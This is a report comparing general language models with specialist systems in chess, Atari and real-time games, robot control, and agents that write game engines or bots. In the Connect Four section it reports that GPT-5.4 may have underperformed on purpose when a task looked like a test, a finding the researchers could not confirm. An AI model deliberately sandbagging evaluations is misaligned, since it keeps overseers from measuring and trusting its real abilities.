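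Given a position and a move, the model writes out the new position and its legal moves, with an estimated chance of winning for each move. Stockfish supplied the estimates in the model's chess training data. The model reached a chess rating of 2923 without search.

In the team's *external* search, an ordinary program builds a tree as AlphaZero does and calls the model to evaluate positions. The program does not need a chess simulator, because the model also supplies the rules. This works because the model rarely makes errors. Even on randomly generated boards unlike anything in a real game, it wrote the next position correctly 99.6 per cent of the time.

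| Simulations per move | Rating | Average seconds per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 |

External search added 65 points with 100 simulations and 286 with 2,000. The rating scale is based on fast games between engines, and the model could not play at that speed. It needed 12 minutes per search to reach 3209, while Stockfish at full strength was rated 3474 with two seconds per move.

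In *internal* search, the model writes the whole tree in its own output, with no outside program to direct it. To train it, the team built small trees of moves, added Stockfish's evaluations and converted the trees into text. The trained model lists the most promising moves, follows each one, evaluates the resulting positions and carries the best result back to the start. In one example, its first estimate favoured the wrong move, but it found the only winning move by looking one step further along three lines.

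Schultz and colleagues found that the model played better when it wrote more tokens, which suggests that the written search improved its choices. They stopped these games once one side had an advantage of 12 pawns, because the model sometimes failed to finish off won positions. The ratings are therefore not directly comparable with those for external search.

The written trees were also tiny. The largest the team tested followed four moves at each of two levels, for 4 + 16 = 20 positions after the starting one. External search can cover a hundred times as many because the outside program keeps track of the tree, whereas internal search must fit the whole tree into one piece of text. But internal search is closer to how a general reasoning model works through a position.

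### Queen

Bhaskar and colleagues presented the chess model Queen in October 2026. It joins a Leela network with 240 million weights to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights and little or no training in chess. Leela processes the board position, and SmolLM3 writes an analysis that ends with a recommended move.

The team connected the two with 16 new layers, which let the language model use Leela's internal numbers as it writes. These layers have no effect at first, to avoid disrupting the language model, and gain influence during training. They pass on results from Leela's middle layers as well as its last one. This may matter because Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's middle layers sometimes contain better answers than its output.

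At first the language model could not interpret Leela's numbers, so the team taught it with computer-generated questions that became harder over time. The first questions were about which pieces stood on which squares, and later ones were about legal moves, captures and checks. The hardest covered the same things, but for the position after a given sequence of up to eight moves. By the end the model answered 96 per cent of the hardest questions correctly.

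To show the model what a written analysis looks like, Bhaskar and colleagues spent about $650 to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse 15,000 positions. They discarded every analysis that recommended an illegal move or a serious mistake, which left 8,602. After training on these, the model had a rating of 1782.

The team then improved it through seven rounds of search and retraining. The idea comes from the Bellman update, the reinforcement-learning rule for working values back from later positions to earlier ones. Queen's developers applied this rule to written explanations as well as to numbers:

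1. The current model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's choice replaces the worst of them.
2. The model analyses the position after each of the three moves. If one of these new analyses contains a mistake, the procedure starts again from that position, where the model evidently has something to learn.
3. Qwen, a larger language model, combines the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, without adding any chess ideas of its own.
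4. Stockfish checks whether the new main line is better than the model's original one. If so, the explanation becomes training data for the next version.

Each round produced between 150,000 and about 285,000 explanations. The ratings after each stage were 1782, 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. The 105-point drop after the fifth round may be chance, since each rating comes from only 32 games, but the total gain of 915 points is far too large for that.

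This training loop resembles AlphaZero's, but AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, while Queen's developers relied on Stockfish to suggest moves, filter the explanations and correct the numerical evaluations in them. Queen's progress therefore does not show that a language model can teach itself chess by thinking about it. The loop would probably have worked much less well without a strong engine to separate good analysis from bad.

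The team also tested how much the model depended on Leela. They replaced the Leela network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, kept the rest of the early training, and stopped training before the seven rounds. This version lost all 32 of its games. The paper gives it a rating of 514, but that number is nominal, because losing every game shows only that a player is much weaker than its opponents.

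The fair comparison for the 514 rating of the version without Leela is the full model's 1782 at the same stage, not its final 2697. Nobody has reported how far the version without Leela would have come after seven rounds. It also did very poorly on puzzles, avoiding a mistake on the first move in 9.7 per cent of them, compared with 73.9 per cent for the full model.

A version with Leela but without the question-and-answer training also lost every game and scored only 1.3 per cent on the puzzles. At this stage, the language model needed both Leela and training in how to interpret it.

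In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 54 per cent of the time. But the choice hardly matters in such positions, so this is weak evidence that Queen has chess judgement of its own. In full games, Queen is clearly weaker than the Leela network it reads. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of expressing the network's knowledge in words.

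Queen is impressive because it explains its moves and plays close to the level of a typical grandmaster. But it is mostly evidence for the value of specialists, because its chess knowledge comes from a specialist network and a specialist engine. Its developers also have not shown that the finished model can still do the other things SmolLM3 could.

### The cost of searching in words

A rough calculation shows how expensive it is to search by writing. The figures are round numbers chosen for illustration. Suppose that a language model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a move and needs 20 tokens to name a move and judge the resulting position. It can then cover

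20,000 / 20 = 1,000 positions

An engine that examines a million positions a second covers ten million in ten seconds, 10,000 times as many as a language model that examines 1,000 positions at 20 tokens each. These assumptions favor the language model, because 20 tokens leave hardly any room for explanation, the model would have to avoid repeating itself, and Stockfish can be hundreds of times faster than the engine assumed here.

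Schultz and colleagues' external search took 729 seconds to run 2,000 simulations, or fewer than three a second. Their copies of Stockfish examined between 350,000 and 700,000 positions a second on a single processor thread, which is at least 100,000 times as fast.

The effect of this speed difference on playing strength is harder to estimate. In the external search, going from 100 to 2,000 simulations added 221 points, or about 51 per doubling. A 10,000-fold advantage is a little more than 13 doublings, which would add about 680 points at the same rate. That estimate is probably too high, because the gains from extra search shrink as players get stronger and more games end in draws.

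### Better judgement and fewer positions

Up to a point, a player with better judgement needs to examine fewer positions. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017 while examining about a thousandth as many positions. Schultz and colleagues' model came within 265 points of full-strength Stockfish with at most 2,000 evaluations per move, while Stockfish could examine around a million positions in its two seconds. Schultz and colleagues estimate that human players also consider only 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. If general models developed excellent chess judgement, a thousand positions might be enough for them to play very well.

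Today's general models lack that judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much weaker than the Leela network, even though Gemini can reason at length before it moves and the network does not search at all, so slow search cannot explain the gap.

In tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol played at about the level of Stockfish limited to 100 positions per move. Stockfish's evaluation network is small and relies on deep search, so a general model that considers only a few dozen positions could be judging each one better than Stockfish does. Nobody outside the laboratories can count the positions in a model's hidden reasoning, so these results don't settle whether general models judge positions better than Stockfish.

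Better judgement also helps engines. If a general model learned to evaluate positions better than Leela, developers could use its evaluations to train a small, fast network, just as Stockfish's developers already use Leela's. The copy would be less accurate than the original, as Ruoss and colleagues found when they copied Stockfish, but the engine could still use it to search millions of positions a second. A language model that searches in text has no comparable way to gain the engine's speed.

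The reply would succeed completely only if a network's judgement became so good that search hardly ever changed its move. The large number of draws in chess makes this conceivable, since no amount of search could beat a player that never made a losing mistake. Existing networks are still some way from that standard. Leela failed on 4.1 per cent of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles when it chose moves by its value function alone, but on only 0.4 per cent when it searched with 400 simulations.

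## Video games and physical control

Chess engines can search an exact game tree. Most video games and all physical machines lack one, so results there show whether specialists have advantages besides search. In Atari games, networks trained on a single game beat the language models tested so far, even without searching. Specialists also control drones and fusion plasmas at speeds no language model can match. General models lead in games that nobody has trained a specialist for, and since September 2026 they have also overtaken dedicated robot models on some tests.

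### Atari with the clock stopped

Specialist agents passed the human reference scores on Atari games years ago. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first learning agent to do so in all 57 games of the standard set. They trained a separate network for each game, and the agent learned when to explore and when to collect points. In *Skiing*, the slowest game to learn, Agent57 needed about 78 billion frames to pass the human score, or some 40 years of play at 60 frames a second. MuZero's median score on the same 57 games was about 20 times the human one, but it scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare.

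Researchers usually report Atari results relative to people, with a formula given in *LLM-Explorer* (2025):

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In *Breakout*, a random player scores 1.7 and a person 30.5, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), so an agent that scores 16.1 is at 50 per cent of human level. Specialists can also fall short of people if they get little training. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists scores after 10 million frames per game for DreamerV3, a general method that trains a new agent for each game. On this scale, DreamerV3 reaches 634 per cent of human level in *Assault* and 27 per cent in *Amidar*.

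*Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024) tested general models as Atari players. The models chose buttons from screenshots and played much worse than people or trained agents. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test, with 20 games and models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model receives the rules, the current frame and a short history, and replies with up to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game pauses until the model replies. Each model has ten runs per game, each covering 30 seconds of play.

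Specialist agents were publicly available for 16 of the games, and they ranked first in 14. Each was trained on its own game with reinforcement learning and chooses actions without looking ahead, so search cannot explain their lead. Speed cannot explain it either, because the games were paused while the language models chose their actions. These were also ordinary specialists, and a stronger one such as Agent57 would probably have won by more.

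Fu and colleagues report ranks and raw scores but no scores relative to people. The usual human reference scores come from much longer games, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of about 4.5 points in 30 seconds of *Breakout*, for example, cannot be compared with the human score of 30.5.

The language models' main weakness was judging motion. Fu and colleagues wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about short sequences of frames. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question about the objects in a single frame correctly, but only 69 per cent of those about how things were moving. GPT-5.4 had the best score on motion, at 74 per cent. In one *Breakout* game, Gemini described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, and then moved the paddle right five times.

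Longer reasoning did not reliably help, since a model that has misread the screen will plan for the wrong situation. Among 50 failed turns by GPT-5.4 at high effort, 37 began with a misreading of positions or movement, and only three were bad plans based on a correct reading. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified these failures; it had answered 93 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Extra information could also do harm. Fu and colleagues asked again about 28 turns in which a model had misjudged where things were. The model repeated this kind of error in 11 cases with the full history and in three with only the current frame.

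*AI GameStore* (2026) compares models with people on 100 games, each played for two minutes. The best model reached 8.5 per cent of the median human score. That figure is a geometric mean in which the lowest possible score for a game is 1, so failures pull it down sharply. A model that matched people in half the games and scored 1 in the rest would get √(100 × 1), or 10 per cent. Models made some progress in about two-thirds of the games and typically reached 10 to 30 per cent of human level in those. Many models took at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of a game.

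### When the game keeps running

People have to play most video games live. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, measured how much a model loses by being slow. They built 100 small games whose clock they could slow or stop, such as one in which the player types a code on a keyboard that keeps rotating. GPT-6 Astra's results at the highest difficulty were:

| Condition | Games passed |
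|---|---|
| Live | 9% |
| Live, with permission to write and run code | 31% |
| Slowed 64 times | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

Pausing the game raised the pass rate by 66 percentage points, so slowness caused most of the failures. Raising the reasoning effort from low to very high increased the pass rate only from 8 to 9 per cent in live play, but from 58 to 66 per cent on versions of the same games that wait for the player.

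Slowing the game by a factor of 64 is roughly equivalent to making the model 64 times faster, which suggests that even a speed-up of that size would leave a gap. But Aggarwal and Welleck chose games in which delay hurts performance. Their checking procedure excluded any game that offered a way to avoid acting in real time, so the 9 per cent is not typical of video games.

Results from live play also depend on how fast a company's servers are. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) avoids this by advancing the game by a fixed amount for every token the model writes. The game still advances further when a model deliberates longer, but a faster server gives no advantage.

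### Games without a specialist

A developer can train a specialist only if the specialist can practise. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games designed to test players on something new. Players get no instructions and must discover the controls, rules and goal by experiment. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

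GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the provider's adapter, which uses OpenAI's own way of storing the model's work. The difference lies in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. If the model works out that touching a blue tile reverses the controls but doesn't write this down, it may have to rediscover the rule in the standard harness, whereas with the adapter it can reuse its earlier reasoning.

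The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. At the same level, the results were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |

At high effort, the adapter added 45 points and more than halved the cost. The model had the same weights in both harnesses, so the 62.7 per cent reflects a limit on its memory more than an inability to understand the games.

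GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to track the situation and plan. Unlike a chess engine, it had to infer the rules before it could look ahead. This method works well in turn-based games with rules simple enough to write down.

The model has also finished *Portal*, a long commercial game in which the player solves 3D puzzles by opening linked holes in walls. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reported the experiment, run by an enthusiast, in September 2026. The run took 3,336 tool calls, or about one every 26 seconds, and would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's usual prices. The game paused whenever the model was thinking, and the model received the character's position as well as screenshots.

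The enthusiast, known as CozyBlaze, warned against treating the run as a benchmark. *Portal* is also a poor test of how a model handles unfamiliar problems, because it came out in 2007 and its solutions are widely available online. GPT-6 Astra may have known many of them in advance, but it still had to navigate 3D rooms and carry out the solutions, which earlier general models could rarely do in games of this kind.

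No specialist competed in either test. ARC Prize does not publish the games it used, so nobody can train on them, and few people would pay to train a network that only plays *Portal*. With unlimited access to one of the ARC games, a learning agent might well master it after millions of attempts. But ARC Prize also measures how few actions a player needs, and an agent that learns as slowly as Agent57 would score very poorly on that measure. The general model wins here because it can start without practice.

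### Specialists for fast machines

Three systems from 2022 and 2023 show what specialists can do in tasks that require quick reactions. All three learned in a simulator through reinforcement learning.

| System | What it controls | Decisions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo Sophy | Cars in a racing game | 10 | Beat a team of top drivers 104–52 |
| Swift | A racing drone | About 100 | Won 15 of 25 races against three champions |
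| DeepMind's plasma controller | Magnetic coils in a fusion machine | 10,000 | Held plasmas in a range of planned shapes |

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) described Sophy, an agent that races in Gran Turismo, in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. The game runs only in real time, so they trained Sophy on a bank of PlayStation consoles, with a separate network for each combination of car and track. Sophy received the shape of the track and the positions of nearby cars as numbers, so it didn't have to interpret images. It lost its first team match 86–70 in July 2021 and won the rematch that October after further training.

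Swift had the harder task of flying a real drone after training in a simulator. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues first trained it for about 100 million simulated steps, which took less than an hour on one workstation. They then flew the real drone, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, added those errors to the simulator and trained Swift further. Swift set the fastest time of the event, but human pilots could often continue after a crash, which Swift had never been trained to do.

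The plasma controller worked on a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma for fusion research. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to set the voltages of 19 coils. A larger network evaluated its actions during training, but only the small one ran on the machine, because it had to respond within a ten-thousandth of a second. The controller also kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

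Newer specialists have gone further. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots, including former world champions, at a race in Abu Dhabi. It used a single camera and a neural network that commanded the motors directly.

These controllers need a simulator only for training and can respond almost at once because they don't search before acting, whereas chess engines use their simulator to search at every move. The controllers' simulators don't have to be exact, although Swift shows that the errors have to be measured and corrected.

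### Ten milliseconds per decision

A controller that acts 100 times a second has 1/100 of a second, or 10 milliseconds, for each decision. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 20 centimetres in that time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPILOT*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 6.1 seconds per call at low reasoning effort. While waiting for one answer, the drone would travel

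20 × 6.1 = 122 metres

and miss 610 decisions. The plasma controller would miss 61,000. Plasmas in that tokamak last only about three seconds, so the experiment would be over before the model's first command arrived.

Legged robots have the same problem. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics* that controlling the joints of a walking robot takes about 83 decisions a second. Without reasoning, the language models they tested made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. GPT-6 Astra lasted five seconds when it directly controlled a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language article *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

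A model can raise its control rate by sending many commands at once. If GPT-6.1 Sol sent 610 commands with each call, the drone would receive 100 a second. But the last command would be based on an image about 12 seconds old, because the model takes 6.1 seconds to answer and the commands take another 6.1 seconds to carry out. That delay may be acceptable for moving a block on a still table, but a drone would hit the first gate that wasn't exactly where the model predicted.

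Reaction time matters separately from control rate. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what its sensors detected, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. People can still race well because they anticipate what comes next. A general model could make up for some of its delay in the same way, but it cannot anticipate a sudden slip or a gust of wind.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

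Robot developers usually deal with the delay by dividing control between two layers. Every few seconds, a general model uses the current scene to set a goal, such as a point for the hand to reach or a direction to walk in. A fast controller reads the sensors many times a second and moves the joints towards that goal.

Berman and colleagues tested language models up to GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at several levels of control. In the direct-control tests, they paused the simulator during each model call, so those results are a best case for the models.

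| What the model did | Best result |
|---|---|
| Tried to stand a fallen humanoid up | No successes |
| Directed a robot arm's hand in small movements | 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| Steered a four-legged robot that had its own walking controller | 54 out of 100 over 11 navigation tasks |

Even with unlimited time, the models were poor at low-level movement. A pretrained walking controller removed most of that difficulty, so the models mainly had to find a route, keep track of where they had been and detect mistakes.

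The same division of work helps in video games. Zhao and colleagues let GPT-6.1 Sol hand over routine play to a short program that reads the screen and acts about every 0.4 seconds. The program returns control when it finishes, meets a situation it was not written for, or has run for two minutes. On 120 browser games running in real time, the model won 68.6 per cent of the time, against 38.3 per cent when each call to the model could produce only one action. In games where an idle player soon loses, its win rate rose from 16.7 to 62.5 per cent.

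### General models on robot tests

Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The model is a generalist among robot controllers, but its developers train it specifically for robots. They often train it by imitation, with a person steering the robot through each task hundreds of times, according to an engineer interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

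General language models without robot-control training have recently caught up with specialist models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into one index. In November 2026, two language models held the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robot control. Playground credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with the recent acceleration in progress.

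Playground also reports that the leader's odds of beating π0, an older robot model, rose more than ninefold in three months, to 104 to 1. This means the leader's win rate rose only from about 92 to 99 per cent. A plainer measure, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time, rose from 25 to 43 per cent, after rising only eight points in the whole previous year.

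Tests on real robots show similar progress. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each 30 times. The model succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to the Chinese article *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026). It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

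*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with conventional control software at picking out the right object. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the conventional software 30 per cent, though each of the model's attempts cost about $5. When GPT-6 Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time, even though the test was easier. A control layer that offers too few movements can therefore prevent a general model from using much of its knowledge.

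Language models probably caught up at controlling robot arms first because an arm fixed to a table doesn't fall over while waiting for the model's output. Berman and colleagues note that pausing the simulator makes much less difference for such an arm than for a walking robot.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of 100 new episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and none finished loading the washing machine.

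Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. A humanoid robot running the model picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
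|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation | Real production lines |
| Tasks | Ten, in changing rooms | One |
| Trained for robots | No | Yes |
| Success | 61 of 100 episodes | 96%, number of trials not disclosed |

DeepMind's robot had one well-defined job, while GPT-6.2 Astra's jobs included several that every model failed, so the 35-point difference doesn't show that training for robots is better. The 96 per cent success rate is promising for a trial, but a factory would need far fewer errors. If the rate applies to each part, a container of ten parts would be filled correctly only 66 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁰).

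### Which layer earns the credit

Researchers can measure what each layer contributes by changing one and keeping the other. Berman and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model that controlled a robot arm, first alone and then with a language model that supervised it and could overrule its movements. On tasks the robot model could already do, supervision made the results worse. Performance dropped sharply with early language models, while with the best recent ones it was almost as good as without supervision. On tasks the robot model could not do alone, the strongest language models improved the results. Success on the familiar tasks therefore came from the robot model, while the language model accounted for some of the success on unfamiliar ones.

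The general model deserves more of the credit when the lower layer is very simple. In the robot-arm tests that 机器之心 describes, GPT-6 Astra chose where the hand should go, and a standard calculation called inverse kinematics found the joint angles to put it there. For example, if an arm has two 30-centimetre segments and the target is about 42 centimetres from the shoulder, the elbow must bend to a right angle. The arm put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, and nearly all the credit belongs to the general model because the calculation uses no information about blocks or bowls.

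The same arm fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in two of 20 attempts. The task depends on feeling contact and adjusting force, which neither GPT-6 Astra nor the joint calculation did well. A specialist controller for the last few millimetres might help more than a better planner.

DeepMind's factory robot also had two layers. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. DeepMind has not published a test with either model replaced, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the 96 per cent success rate. Results on other tasks suggest that the movement layer matters a great deal. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox 93 per cent of the time, while an earlier model never succeeded.

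The models' contribution is harder to determine for the simulated humanoid. A model that needs seconds per call can't keep a walking robot balanced in real time, so either the simulation paused for each call or a faster controller moved the legs. All the models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, only months after Berman and colleagues found that none could get the same type of humanoid to stand up. A shared walking controller is a more likely explanation for this sudden, uniform success than nine models learning to balance at once. The models' scores differ mainly on the other tasks, where their own planning and code had more influence on the result.

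## General models that write or call specialist programs

A general model that plays a game badly can still provide a strong player by calling an existing engine, writing a new one, or building a program that learns through self-play. According to Chessdom, a chess news site, language models are surprisingly good at building chess programs. One way to judge how much credit the general model deserves is to replace it and see whether the results change, as with the layers of a robot's control system.

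### Calling an engine

To use Stockfish, a language model has to recognise that the user is asking about a chess position, write the position in FEN, start the engine and pass on its move. If the model puts a piece on the wrong square, the engine will find an excellent move for the wrong position. Models that make no such mistakes would all get the same rating with Stockfish, and a lower one with a weak engine.

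A model that calls tools is still general in one sense, because it can use a chess engine for one question and a calculator or a protein-structure program for the next, and the user doesn't have to know which tool to choose. A specialist chess engine such as Stockfish can't make that choice. But calling a tool only works where somebody has already built a good one.

### Writing a chess engine

*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes 34 chess engines that coding agents wrote in 17 programming languages. The agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are language models that can edit files and run programs on a developer's computer. Acher usually began with a short request for an engine, then installed missing tools, reported errors and asked for a higher Elo rating. The agents had to choose the chess techniques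 themselves, and a later check of 374 follow-up prompts found none in which Acher had prescribed one.

The agents also estimated how strong their engines were, usually from games against weakened versions of Stockfish. Acher and Jézéquel then measured the engines against five opponents with known ratings. These are some of the results:

| Language | Agent's estimate | Measured rating |
|---|---|---|
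| Java | 2212 | 2096 |
| Rust | 1879 | 1989 |
| C | 1997 | 1440 |
| x86-64 assembly | 2481 | 1403 |
| TeX | 1300 | Too slow to test |

The Java engine was the strongest. It took three prompts and about $2 of tokens at the paper's standard prices. It has the rating of a good club player, about 1,500 points below Stockfish.

Most of the agents' estimates were 200 to 1,100 points too high. They typically relied on 10 to 30 games per opponent, played at a fraction of a second per move. These errors also limited how much the engines improved, because the agents used the estimates to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. Acher and Jézéquel resumed work on the C engine with two properly rated opponents for it to practise against, and it gained about 380 points at a cost of about $30. They tried this only once, and part of the gain may have come from the extra work rather than the opponents.

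The choice of programming language mattered partly because a slower program searches fewer positions. Codex translated the Java engine into Rust and COBOL, keeping the same design. The Rust version was rated 1922 and the COBOL version 1404.

TeX, a language for typesetting documents, was an even less suitable choice. It has no built-in arrays, and a procedure can return a result only by changing a global variable. The agent still produced an engine that plays legal chess and looks two half-moves ahead, but it takes more than 30 seconds per move, so it would lose tournament games on time.

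### Training a new specialist

In April 2026, Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan published a test of whether coding agents could build a program that learns a game by itself. Each agent had three hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card to write and train an AlphaZero-style player for Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The prompt specified self-play and tree search, but the agents had to write all the code and decide how to spend the time.

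Four agents each had eight trials to write a program that plays Connect Four. The researchers then played the finished programs against each other and against a solver that plays perfectly. When moving first, Claude Opus 4.7's programs beat the solver in seven of eight trials. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so in at most two.

The first player in Connect Four can always force a win, so when the solver moved second, it could avoid losing only if its opponent made a mistake. In seven trials, Opus 4.7's programs made no such mistake. This shows near-perfect play, at least in the positions that arose in those games, but not better play than the solver's, because the solver would also have won if it had moved first.

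Some of Opus 4.7's programs had a higher overall rating in the tournament than the solver, although the solver plays perfectly. A solver doesn't need to look for moves that will confuse a weak opponent, so another program may win more games from lost positions.

Changing the general model made a large difference here, unlike when the model calls Stockfish. All the agents had the same task, hardware and three-hour limit, and Opus 4.7 did much better than Opus 4.6. In January 2026, no leading agent could reliably complete the task.

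GPT-5.4's result is harder to interpret because the model used far less of its allotted time than the others. It used much more in 16 further trials with shorter prompts that looked less like a test. This change is consistent with deliberate underperformance, though the researchers could not establish that. The extra time did not clearly make its programs stronger.

Chess is much harder than Connect Four, but a person working with a general model can train a strong specialist for it on a home computer. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) presents a chess engine that Claude wrote in about a week under Hogarth's direction. Sable combines alpha-beta search with a small, fast network of the kind Stockfish uses. The network started from zero and learned from Sable's own games in four rounds. Each round's network scored the positions for the next round.

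When another chess programmer asked who had contributed what, Hogarth replied that most of the technical choices had come from Claude. Hogarth set goals, such as making the engine faster or adding a network trained by self-play, then ran the training and the test games. Hogarth also judged whether each gain was real or noise, and dropped a couple of supposed improvements after testing. Many of the agents in Acher and Jézéquel's project lacked this kind of reliable testing.

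Hogarth estimated Sable's rating from matches against engines that already had ratings on CCRL's list for fast games:

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Sable's score | Games | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inanis 1.6.0 | 3000 | 70% | 100 | 3150 |
| Stash 27 | 3057 | 76% | 180 | 3260 |
| Stash 30 | 3166 | 54% | 180 | 3195 |
| Stash 32 | 3252 | 43% | 180 | 3200 |

The last column comes from the Elo formula. A score of 70 per cent, for example, corresponds to a lead of 147 points, which puts Sable at about 3150. Hogarth settled on roughly 3200 and invited others to test the engine. The four figures agree fairly well, given margins of error of 50 to 75 points. But three of the opponents are versions of Stash, so if Sable's style works especially well against Stash, all three figures will be too high.

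Hogarth later renamed the engine Onyx and reported that version 2.0 was about 190 points stronger. In *Rexigon chess*, silentshark described an earlier engine built with Claude 3.5, which another forum member put at 2400. That engine used a simple hand-written evaluation instead of a trained network, so Sable's higher rating is not due only to better models.

### One hour to write a StarCraft bot

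*StarCraft: Brood War* is a strategy game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. Today's language models are too slow to control an army directly, but they can write a program in advance that reacts as fast as the game requires.

In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model one hour to write such a program, or bot, in C++. The models started with a bot that only gathers minerals, the source code of three demonstration bots, and libraries for simulating combat and analysing maps. They could play practice games against opponents of several strengths and read reports on those games, but had no internet access.

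Each model wrote five bots in separate runs, and every bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only about 19 of its 270 games (7 per cent) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, a deficit of about 450 Elo points. Against all 13 opponents, including the demonstration bots, the models in third to fifth place won between 37 and 39 per cent of their games.

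How much a model practised against strong opponents predicted its score better than anything else McPheeters examined. GPT-6 Astra began playing the strongest bots early in the hour, while its own bot was still losing to them. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 per cent after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

The one-hour limit probably accounts for some of the gap. McPheeters wrote in the benchmark's first version, *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026), that the best models now benefit significantly from working for longer than an hour. But the games used only three maps and one of the game's three factions, and McPheeters considers real tournaments significantly harder. The 7 per cent figure shows what a model can do in an hour under simplified conditions, and a longer test could give a quite different result.

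### Writing only the simulator

A general model can also write the rules of a game as a program, called a code world model, and leave a standard search algorithm to choose the moves. Given a position and a move, the program returns the next position, the legal moves and, when the game ends, the result. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early version.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to ten two-player games. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules and five example games, and it wrote a simulator in Python. The researchers' software checked whether the simulator reproduced every step of the examples. After each failure, Gemini received the error and tried again, until the simulator passed every check or the budget ran out. During play, a Monte Carlo tree search ran 1,000 simulations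 per move on the finished simulator.

The search player competed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves and was given the same rules and examples. The search player matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, the search player won every match-up and played about as well as a search that used the true rules. The researchers invented four of the ten games, so programs for those games could not have been in Gemini's training data.

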